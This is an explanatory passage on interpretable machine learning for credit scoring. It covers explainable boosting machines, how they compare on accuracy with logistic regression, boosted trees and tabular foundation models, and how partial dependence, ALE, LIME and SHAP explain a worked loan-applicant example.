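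Hsiao and colleagues measured such a loss in an EBM that predicted where the ground had spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites. Very shallow groundwater lowered the model's predicted risk, though wet soil near the surface should increase the danger. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just two of them.

Researchers redrew the curves for groundwater depth, shaking and distance from the river to match the effects expected from physics. They then replaced the parts of the related heat maps that differed most from the new curves, because those parts would have counteracted the corrections. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80.

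At one site near the river, with strong shaking, the original heat map contributed −3.7, and the model correctly predicted that the ground would not spread. After the edit, the heat map contributed +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted that the ground would spread. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. The data did not include soil type, and the model may have used the other features to compensate.

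This is plausible, but the edit may also have removed a useful substitute for soil type. Data from another earthquake would help show which model works better in new places. A lender would face the same choice, and a fall of 0.08 in AUC would be very costly. It should want evidence from a different period or group of borrowers before it accepts an edit that lowers AUC this much.

A monotonicity constraint is usually a milder edit, because isotonic regression changes only the parts of a curve that break the required order. Hsiao and colleagues went further for groundwater and shaking, replacing the entire original curves with S-shaped ones fitted to the points they trusted.

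Editing can also move an error elsewhere, because correlated features often have contributions that offset each other. Suppose people with many credit cards also tend to have high total limits, and the model gives one such applicant −0.3 for the number of cards and +0.3 for the total limit, which cancel out. If a credit officer finds the −0.3 implausible and deletes the term for the number of cards, the +0.3 remains and the applicant's log-odds are 0.3 too high.

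If the analyst removes the column and retrains, correlated features can take over part of its effect, just as they can get around a constraint during training. The rest of the effect is lost, and prediction error may rise most for small groups. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, removed race from an EBM that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. The overall prediction error rose by only 0.1%, but it rose by 6% for Asian defendants, though this figure is very uncertain because there were just 31 of them. In a census dataset with 32,561 people, removing sex from a model of income raised the error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. After an edit, a bank should check the results for each affected group as well as the overall results.

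### One fact in two columns

Suppose the lender's data contains card use at the end of the month and average card use over the same month. For nearly every borrower, the two numbers are almost equal. The EBM trains on them in turn, so each column ends up with about half of the effect:

| Term | One card-use column | Two card-use columns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Card use, month-end | +1.1 | +0.55 |
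| Card use, monthly average | (not in the data) | +0.55 |
| Missed payment | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Income | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Card use with missed payment | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | **−0.2** | **−0.2** |

Both models give the same applicant a 45% probability of default, and both charts are exact. However, the main reason for the refusal changes from card use in the model with one column to the missed payment in the model with two.

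Different training would produce a different split. Chang and colleagues compared the normal EBM with a greedy version that trains on the most useful feature at each step. The greedy version tends to give most of the weight to strong features and little to others that carry the same information. It would probably keep card use at the top of the applicant's chart, but it would make one of the two columns look irrelevant.

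The error bars may not show that the division of the effect comes from the training method. Every bag uses the same rotation, so every bag can divide the effect in roughly the same way, and the bars around 0.55 could then be narrow.

When the overlap is obvious, the lender can drop one of the columns before training, or add their contributions together and report 1.1 for card use. Adding them is legitimate because the model also adds them. Card use, total debt and number of cards are harder to handle because they overlap without being the same thing. Someone has to decide which columns count as one reason, and that decision may determine which reason comes first.

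### Equally accurate models with different curves

More than one curve may fit the data, both because features can be correlated and because different algorithms can produce different curves. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the best four, which included the EBM and a model made of splines, were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

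Their curves could still differ greatly. On the Florida data, the greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. The greedy EBM's AUC was 0.745 and the spline model's was 0.743, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Someone who picked the greedy EBM for its higher AUC would have concluded that race hardly mattered.

EBMs do well in some tests of how accurate an algorithm's curves are. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, which would alert a careful reader to the problem. The spline curve smoothed over the drop and was distorted from 300 to 600. A lender that wants to find missing incomes or old policy thresholds in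 its records would therefore prefer an EBM's curves.

However, an EBM's graphs can show jumps that don't exist. Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from known curves, then checked how well each algorithm recovered those curves. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the EBM still showed a jump at 225. They also compared each algorithm's worst results across the different kinds of true curve, on a scale where the best algorithm for a dataset could score 100 and the worst 0. The EBM averaged 38, compared with 54 for a method that favours flat curves with a few jumps and 52 for an additive version of the boosting program XGBoost.

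Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs overall, and the EBM had the best combined rank on their six criteria. The work began during an internship at Microsoft, and Caruana, one of InterpretML's creators, is a co-author, but they also published results that were bad for the EBM. Their work gives banks good reason to fit more than one kind of additive model and to be suspicious of any pattern that appears in only one.

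Changing an EBM's settings can change how important a feature is in the model. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) tuned an EBM that predicts whether people have high incomes. They searched for settings that kept the AUC high and narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women classed as high earners. The importance of sex as a feature fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and its rank fell from fourth to tenth. The AUC barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.928.

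They take this as evidence that the model relies less on sex, but the importance score alone can't establish that, because other features, such as occupation, could have taken over some of the same information. The gap between the two groups' predictions is a better measure of whether the tuning worked.

Analysts also need to know whether a curve differs from a flat line by more than chance. Testing this normally means refitting the EBM many times on resampled data, which is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method. It replaces the usual sum of trees with a moving average, which makes the training settle on a solution that statisticians know how to analyse. With enough data, the errors in the predictions follow a normal distribution, so analysts can calculate the uncertainty from theory.

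They also prove that the average squared error shrinks in proportion to p/n^(2/3), where p is the number of features and n is the number of cases. Eight times as many loans would therefore cut the squared error to about a quarter. No method can improve on this rate in general for the curves they consider, whose steepness is limited.

That condition matters in lending because the guarantee doesn't cover jumps. If a bank once refused almost everyone with card use above 80%, its records may contain a real jump at 80%. Better error bars also can't show which of two near-duplicate columns is responsible for an effect, or that a helpful phone call explains a low default rate. They would be most useful for deciding whether to take a bump in a curve seriously.

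### Hundreds of curves and unreadable columns

The running example has three features, but Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They call the model intelligible, but they explain it by showing the six largest contributions for each of three patients, rather than by showing the whole model.

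The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, against an average of 9%, a difference of about 5 on the log-odds scale. The six contributions add up to about 1.5, or about 30% of that difference. The rest came from terms that the chart leaves out. Four of the six overlap heavily, because they count hospital stays over the past 3, 6 and 12 months and over the patient's whole history.

Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and they estimate that fewer than 100 terms often matter for any one patient, far fewer than the full 4,456. But a loan officer won't read 100 graphs for each application, and a model built from hundreds of overlapping credit-bureau columns could easily require that many.

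One remedy is to use fewer features, but Chang and colleagues found that this increased prediction error. On the census data, their greedy EBM, which relies on fewer features, had 5% more error than the normal EBM overall and 19% more for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. A feature that matters only to a small group adds little to overall accuracy, so it is among the first that a simplified model leaves out. A lender that simplifies its model should check which borrowers are worse off as a result.

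Readable curves are also of little use if no one knows what the columns measure. Liyanage and Thayasivam report an AUC of 0.98 for an EBM on a well-known set of European card transactions, whose publishers had anonymised the features to protect customers. The EBM can show an investigator exactly how much a column contributed to a fraud alert, but not what that column measures.

Banks can create the same problem for themselves by using a supplier's score, such as a "behaviour score", as an input to an EBM. The applicant's chart might accurately show +1.1 for the behaviour score, but it won't show how the supplier's model produced that score. It is better to use the score's inputs directly, if the supplier will provide them. Otherwise the bank should treat the whole system as a black box, even though its last step is an EBM.

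### Curves that look like causes

A curve that rises steeply with card use doesn't show that using less of the limit makes people safer borrowers. If the bank doubles an applicant's limit, card use falls from 90% to 45%, and its contribution to the score might fall from +1.1 to zero. The applicant still owes as much as before and can now borrow more, so the lower score could be a bad prediction even though it follows the curve accurately.

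*NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents an additive model made with neural networks, warns that patterns in such graphs are associations and that causal claims need a proper causal study. Caruana and colleagues say the same about their own models, and also note that the curves for the remaining features can change when an analyst adds or removes a correlated one. The effect of card use on default can't depend on which other columns a bank stores, so the curve for card use can't in general measure that effect.

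Even a clear feature of a graph can be hard to interpret. In Caruana and colleagues' graph for age, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump has fairly narrow error bars, and they suggest that retirement might explain it, through changes in activity or health insurance. They suggest that the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or might be an artefact of the model. Training on a fresh sample could show whether a jump persists, but not what causes it.

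A bank could test how card limits affect defaults by raising the limits of a randomly chosen group of existing customers and comparing their defaults over the next year or two with those of similar customers whose limits stayed the same. This would be slow. Some customers might also borrow more than they can repay, so the bank should start with a small group and modest increases.

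## Does an interpretable model predict worse?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models are usually no less accurate than black boxes on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). Many lenders and researchers assume instead that a model simple enough to read must miss some of the patterns in the data, so a lender that wants the best predictions has to use a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest on models that people can read from the start.

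Whether an interpretable model predicts worse depends on the type of model. In credit studies, plain logistic regression often scores a few hundredths of AUC below boosted trees. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) score the same as boosted trees or slightly lower in the few studies that include them.

### Why a readable model might do as well

Rudin's reason is that many different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error is close to that of the best model, f*:

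Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε

The analyst chooses the margin, ε. If the best model's average error is 0.300 and the lender tolerates 1% more, the set contains every model with an error of up to 0.303.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines an argument that a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model under weak assumptions. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a complicated model and every model that makes similar predictions. Suppose also that for each complicated model, there is a simple one that makes similar predictions. For example, replacing a wavy curve for card use with a few flat steps may barely change anyone's score. Then the set contains at least one simple model.

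Credit data probably produces large Rashomon sets. People often default because they lose a job or fall ill, which lenders can't predict from an application form, so even the best model makes many errors and many other models can be almost as accurate. Features also overlap, so a model can get the same information from different columns. For example, the additive models that Chang and colleagues compared were almost equally accurate.

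But the argument assumes that the set is large, and a lender can only find out by trying. It also leaves open how close in accuracy the models must be. A researcher may ignore a difference of 0.01 in AUC that would mean hundreds more defaults for a large lender. And a mathematically simple model can still be unreadable to a loan officer. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further than Rudin's original argument. It points out that analysts can now compute Rashomon sets, and concludes that there is often no excuse for continuing to use black boxes, though how often this holds in lending has to be tested empirically.

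### InterpretML's own comparison

Nori and colleagues published an early test with the first release of InterpretML in 2019. XGBoost and LightGBM are two popular programs for boosted trees, and a random forest averages many trees that the software grows separately. These are the AUCs on four of the five datasets:

| Data | Rows | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
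| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |
| Phone customers who leave | 7,043 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| High income | 32,561 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |

On the fifth dataset, about breast cancer, every model scored at least 0.992.

The most striking result is LightGBM's 0.685 on card fraud. LightGBM and XGBoost build the same general kind of model, so a limit of boosted trees can hardly explain a gap of almost 0.3 between them. All the models ran on their default settings, and LightGBM's were probably a bad fit for this data, perhaps because fraud is so rare. A bank's analyst would have noticed the problem and changed the settings.

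This makes the small differences in the table hard to trust too, including those that favour the EBM. The EBM may have been at a disadvantage, because its developers had chosen its default settings for speed. The table also has no error bars, and with 303 heart patients, a few cases could change the models' ranking. The larger gaps in the table are more informative. On the phone-customer data, logistic regression scored 0.046 below XGBoost, while the EBM matched XGBoost.

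### How much does logistic regression lose?

The usual reference point in credit scoring is a 2015 benchmark in which Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, report that ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC in that benchmark. The 41 methods did not include XGBoost or LightGBM.

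Newer studies disagree about the size of the gap. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a one-year default rate of 15.2%. Kanziga and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted the next month. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used loans from the American platform Lending Club. They trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years, which is closer to a bank's situation than a random split. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, averaged results over 14 datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers each. Their best boosting program was CatBoost, an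 alternative to XGBoost.

| Study | Logistic regression | More complex model | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva | 0.734 | 0.792 (neural network) | 0.058 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | 0.719 | 0.775 (XGBoost) | 0.056 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 0.715 | 0.750 (CatBoost) | 0.035 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.669 (XGBoost) | 0.003 |

The gap on the Taiwanese cards is clearly larger than noise. Kanziga and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.048 to 0.066 for the advantage of their model, which performed as well as XGBoost. Alcarva's gap is probably real too. If he held back a fifth of the applications for testing, the test set included about 600 defaults, and the standard error of the gap is at most 0.017 by a standard formula, less than a third of the gap itself.

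The Lending Club gap of 0.003 has no confidence interval, and Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so different settings could easily erase or widen the gap.

The 14-dataset average is harder to judge. Baesens and colleagues ranked CatBoost, logistic regression and two other models on each dataset, and a statistical test found no significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression. But the test has little power with only 14 datasets, and it ignores the size of each difference. The choice of boosting program also mattered. XGBoost averaged 0.725, about 0.01 above logistic regression and 0.025 below CatBoost.

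A plain logistic regression may also be a weaker baseline than a bank's real scorecard, which usually splits features into bands. But bands don't always close the gap. Kanziga and colleagues used them in the logistic regression they fitted to the Taiwanese card data, and a gap remained. That model had no terms for pairs of features, and each feature's effect could only rise or only fall across its bands.

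Comparing predicted probabilities can exaggerate how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. Kanziga and colleagues also predicted who has a bank account in four East African countries. They measured errors by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Their logistic regression scored 0.158 and their more complex model 0.085. Most of the gap arose because they had trained the regression as if the rarer outcome were more common, which distorts its probabilities. Correcting for this lowered the regression's score to 0.088 without changing how it ranked people.

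Converting a gap in AUC into a number of defaults requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of defaulters and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, and a lender with a 15.2% default rate gets 100,000 applications and refuses the riskiest 20%. Of the 80,000 approved borrowers, about 8,400 would default if the model's AUC were 0.734, and about 7,200 if it were 0.792. By the same calculation, a gap of 0.006 would change the number of defaults by roughly 120.

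Banks must hold capital, which is shareholders' money, against losses, and some use their own default models to calculate how much they need. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate by Alonso and Carbó that machine learning could reduce this requirement by 12.4% to 17%. A bank that must hold 100 million against its loans could then use 12.4 to 17 million of it elsewhere. This is a benefit only if the new model estimates the risk accurately, since a model that underestimated defaults would also reduce the requirement.

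Boosted trees may not predict better than logistic regression when few borrowers default. Baesens and colleagues took six large datasets and removed more and more of the defaulters. At a default rate of 15%, CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, had an AUC of 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. At 0.25%, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 0.689 to 0.683. A bank that lends to large companies, which seldom default, might see a similar result, though its data would differ from consumer loan data with most defaulters removed.

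Using a plain linear model reduced accuracy more when predicting how much of a defaulted loan the lender would fail to recover. Across seven datasets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in these losses, while CatBoost explained 49%.

### How much does an EBM lose?

On the Lending Club loans, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. None of the models had much tuning, so this is stronger evidence that the EBM predicts about as well as the other two models than that it predicts better. Schwartz and colleagues also cite a 2023 credit scoring study by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas, in which EBMs performed about as well as XGBoost.

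The result is not very surprising. An EBM already has curves and pair terms, so the main advantage left to boosted trees is that they can easily combine three or more features. On the Lending Club data, adding up to nine pair terms to a small EBM improved its F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%. Combining features helped so little that the trees had almost no advantage left. An EBM would probably do worse for a lender whose defaults depend on combinations of three or four features.

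Schwartz and colleagues then ranked the features by their importance in XGBoost and fitted EBMs to the top ones. Accuracy barely improved beyond ten of the 87 features. A credit committee could go through an EBM with ten curves in one meeting.

They also tested penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed in 2022 to improve logistic regression with simple rules from trees. PLTR first fits tiny trees with one or two splits and turns them into yes-or-no columns. One column might record whether card use is above 80%, and another whether card use is at most 80% and the borrower has missed more than one payment. It then fits a logistic regression to the original features and all these columns, with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero. The result is still a list of points, like a scorecard. On the Lending Club data, PLTR predicted worse than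 both the EBM and XGBoost.

Kanziga and colleagues instead keep a logistic regression and use boosted trees to correct its predicted probability. This hybrid had an AUC of 0.776 on the Taiwanese card data. Its AUC differed from XGBoost's by 0.001 (confidence interval −0.004 to 0.006), so the two were practically equal.

The hybrid is only partly readable. Suppose the logistic regression gives an applicant a 15% probability of default and the trees, which nobody can read, add 8 percentage points. The total of 23% is above the lender's 20% cut-off, so the lender refuses the loan because of the trees. Kanziga and colleagues would attribute 15/23, or 65%, of this prediction to the logistic regression. They treat a prediction as driven by the trees when that share is below 70%, as it was in 65% of the Taiwanese cases.

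Only 6% of cases counted as fully interpretable, meaning a share of at least 90%. These borrowers were very risky, and 69.5% of them defaulted. The formula partly explains this pattern because, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge, it tends to count high predictions as interpretable. If the regression gives 90% and the trees again add 8 points, the share is 92%. A lender most needs to explain its refusals, so readable scores for very risky applicants are useful. But applicants near the cut-off, for whom the correction can change the decision, are less likely to get them.

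### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are now strong competitors to boosted trees. Developers train these neural networks once, mostly on artificial data, and lenders can then apply them to their own tables without further training.

To train TabPFN, a program invents a random rule that connects some features to an outcome. It generates a table from this rule and hides some of the outcomes, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table. After millions of such tables, it has become good at finding patterns in new ones. A lender gives it a table of past loans, D, and a new applicant's features, x. The network then estimates

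p(default | x, D)

which is the probability of default given both the applicant's features and everything in the lender's table.

Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on their 14 default datasets, and the top four were all tabular foundation models. TabPFN-3, the newest version of TabPFN, came first with an average AUC of 0.764. It beat CatBoost, which averaged 0.750, on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the advantage was small. Treating differences below 0.01 as too small to matter, Baesens and colleagues estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal. The probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression was 87%. The original TabPFN, also a foundation model, averaged 0.703, which was below logistic regression.

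TabPFN-3's advantage was larger with little data. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine large datasets to 750 borrowers each, TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 borrowers, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009. A lender with a new product and few past loans therefore has the most to gain from TabPFN-3.

However, TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The average error of logistic regression was less than 0.1 points. A lender using TabPFN-3 with a fixed 20% cut-off would approve some people it meant to refuse, unless it first corrected the probabilities using loans with known outcomes.

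None of the 33 methods was an EBM, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing one over TabPFN-3. An EBM that matches XGBoost could still be well behind TabPFN-3, because XGBoost trailed it by 0.039.

TabPFN is also harder to understand than boosted trees. A lender can at least print out the numbers in its trees. TabPFN's prediction for each applicant depends on the developers' network and on the whole table of past loans, so adding or removing some old loans can change the score. Baesens and colleagues also ask whether a pattern in the predictions comes from the lender's borrowers or from the artificial tables.

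A lender that would never base decisions on TabPFN can still use it as a benchmark. It can fit an EBM to its older loans, give TabPFN the same loans, and compare how many defaults each would have avoided among newer ones. If TabPFN would have avoided only a few dozen more a year, the readable model is probably worth the extra defaults. If it would have avoided a thousand more, the lender should look for what the EBM is missing, such as a combination of three features, before deciding it needs a black box.

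## How do LIME, SHAP and related methods explain a black-box model?

A lender can study a black-box model by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. Partial dependence, accumulated local effects and Morris sensitivity analysis use these outputs to describe the whole model, while LIME and SHAP use them to explain the prediction for a single applicant.

Suppose the lender replaces its EBM with boosted trees that happen to give every applicant the same log-odds as the EBM did. This is unlikely in practice, but it means we can compare each explanation with the EBM's own terms. For the invented applicant, those terms were a starting value of −2.2, +1.1 for card use, +0.8 for the missed payment, −0.2 for income and +0.3 for card use and the missed payment together, for a total of −0.2. Below, f is the function that turns an applicant's features into log-odds.

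### Describing the whole model

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. To find its value at 90% card use, the analyst takes a table of past borrowers, changes everyone's card use to 90%, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, rᵢ)

Here x is the chosen level of card use, n is the number of borrowers, and rᵢ is borrower i's other features. The analyst repeats the calculation at other levels and joins the results into a curve. InterpretML's *PartialDependence* uses ten levels by default.

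If the features are independent, the other terms average to zero, and the curve is at −1.1 for 90% card use and −2.5 for 30%. These values are 1.1 above and 0.3 below the model's average of −2.2, and the EBM's own curve for card use shows the same differences.

InterpretML's *Partial Dependence Plot* warns that the method assumes independent features and can mislead when they are not. Setting everyone's card use to 90% of the limit creates borrowers who could hardly exist, such as people who owe almost nothing on a high-limit card but are using 90% of it. The trees were not trained on any such borrowers, so their predictions for them may be meaningless, but the method still includes those predictions in the average.

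Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this. (He and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version in 2020.) The analyst sorts borrowers into bins by card use and changes each person's card use only as far as the edges of their own bin. For the bin from 80% to 90%, the procedure is:

1. Take only the borrowers whose card use is in this range.
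2. Query the model twice for each of them, once with card use at 90% and once at 80%, keeping their other features the same.
3. Average the differences.

Adding up these averages from the lowest bin to the highest gives the curve, which the analyst then shifts so that it averages zero. In symbols, before the shift,

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)]

where zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of bin k, nₖ is the number of borrowers in it, the inner sum covers those borrowers, and the outer sum covers every bin up to the one that contains x.

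Partial dependence and ALE can give different results. Suppose that going from 80% to 90% card use adds 0.3 to the log-odds of people who recently missed a payment and 0.1 to everyone else's. Suppose also that 10% of all borrowers recently missed a payment, but 30% of those in the 80–90% range did. The partial dependence curve averages over all borrowers and rises by 0.12 (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1). The ALE curve rises by 0.16 (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) because it averages over only the borrowers in that range, who are near their limit.

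ALE compares each borrower with a copy that differs only in card use, which keeps the effect of card use separate from the effect of missed payments. Averaging the predictions for borrowers whose card use really is about 90% would mix the two effects, because these borrowers also miss more payments.

Apley tested ALE and partial dependence plots on artificial data with two closely correlated features whose true effects he knew. He generated 50 datasets of 200 cases and fitted a neural network to each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. He favors ALE less clearly for models with strong interactions. If a model multiplies two correlated features, the two methods produce different curves for each feature, and Apley calls the debate about which is better "largely academic" because neither curve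 means much without considering the other feature.

ALE also needs only two queries per borrower, while partial dependence needs one for every level. With 50,000 past loans and 50 levels, that means 100,000 queries instead of 2.5 million. InterpretML's documented explainers don't include ALE, but Apley published an R package for it.

Morris sensitivity analysis needs even fewer queries, though it ranks features instead of drawing curves. According to GEMSEO's *uncertainty / sensitivity / morris*, the software starts from some combination of feature values, changes the first feature by a small amount and records how much the output changes. Keeping that change, it does the same with the second feature, and so on until it has changed every feature once. This takes d + 1 queries for d features. The software then repeats this from many starting points.

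Each feature then has a list of effects, which the software summarises by their mean, mean absolute value and standard deviation, as *sensitivity.sensitivity_morris* explains for another implementation. Suppose an increase in income raises the log-odds by 0.2 from half of the starting points and lowers them by 0.2 from the other half. The mean effect is zero, but the mean absolute effect of 0.2 shows that the model uses income. The standard deviation, also 0.2, shows that the effect of income varies, either because it is nonlinear or because it depends on another feature.

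For a model with 300 features, Morris analysis from 100 starting points requires 30,100 queries. Partial dependence with ten levels per feature and 50,000 loans would require 150 million, although an analyst could reduce this by using a sample of the loans. Morris analysis can therefore identify which features of a supplier's model to examine more closely with relatively few queries. It varies feature values without regard to how common they are, so a high rank doesn't mean that a feature matters for many real borrowers.

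### LIME

A curve for the whole model doesn't explain why the lender refused one applicant. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does this by fitting a simple model that imitates the black box near that applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with these steps:

1. Create many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off. For a text, this means deleting words. For a loan application, it could mean replacing the applicant's card use with a typical value.
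2. Query the black box for its prediction on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted predictions, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model, g, minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are still on, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the explanation to K features, because no one can take in hundreds. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls.

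The applicant has only three features, so there are eight possible copies, including the original. Suppose that switching a feature off replaces it with a value at which its terms contribute nothing, and that D² is the number of features switched off. With σ = 1, the original has a weight of 1, and copies with one, two or three features off have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. Fitting the linear model to all eight copies with three different kernel widths gives:

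| | Narrow kernel (σ = 0.4) | Medium kernel (σ = 1) | Very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.50 | −2.36 | −2.28 |
| Card use | +1.40 | +1.32 | +1.25 |
| Missed payment | +1.10 | +1.02 | +0.95 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **−0.20** | **−0.22** | **−0.28** |

Each column uses the same model and applicant. A linear model of single features has no term for the 0.3 that comes from card use and the missed payment together, so the fit spreads it over the other terms in a way that depends on the kernel width. With the narrow kernel, LIME assigns the full 0.3 to each feature and lowers the starting value to compensate. With the wide kernel, it assigns half to each feature, but the total differs slightly from the model's −0.2.

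Users must also choose how many copies to create, how to measure distance, what switching a feature off means, and how many features to report. A real model has far too many possible copies to use them all, so LIME draws a random sample, and a second run can give a somewhat different answer. Partly for this reason, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues usually explain a probability, and even the EBM's separate terms interact in a probability, because adding 1.1 to the log-odds has a different effect at 10% than at 50%.

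LIME takes fairly little compute, at least for tables. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. No linear explanation will be faithful if the black box is highly non-linear near the applicant, so they also suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user. This is good practice for any bank that uses LIME.

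LIME can reveal when an accurate model relies on a quirk of its data. In one example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A lender's model could rely on a similar quirk, such as a blank income field.

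### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

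A coalition, S, is a set of features whose values the method treats as known. Its value, v(S), is the model's average output when the applicant's own values fill those features and other people's values fill the rest. To find the value of the coalition that contains only card use, for example, the software combines the applicant's 90% with the missed payments and incomes of 1,000 past borrowers, queries the model 1,000 times and averages the results. The past borrowers are the reference population. The Shapley value of feature i is

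φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every coalition that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what a feature adds on average, if the features become known one at a time in random order.

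For the invented applicant, assume that the features are independent and that the pair term is centred, so that it averages zero whenever either card use or the missed payment is unknown. The eight coalitions have these values:

| Known features | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −2.2 |
| Card use | −1.1 |
| Missed payment | −1.4 |
| Income | −2.4 |
| Card use, missed payment | 0.0 |
| Card use, income | −1.3 |
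| Missed payment, income | −1.6 |
| All three | −0.2 |

Card use adds 1.1 if it comes before the missed payment and 1.4 if it comes after, wherever income falls in the order. Each case occurs in three of the six orderings, so the Shapley value of card use is 1.25. The missed payment adds 0.8 or 1.1, which averages 0.95. Income always adds −0.2. The three values sum to 2.0, exactly the difference between the average output of −2.2 and the applicant's output of −0.2.

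| | EBM's own terms | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Card use | +1.1 | +1.25 |
| Missed payment | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| Income | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Card use with missed payment | +0.3 | (split equally) |
| **Total** | **−0.2** | **−0.2** |

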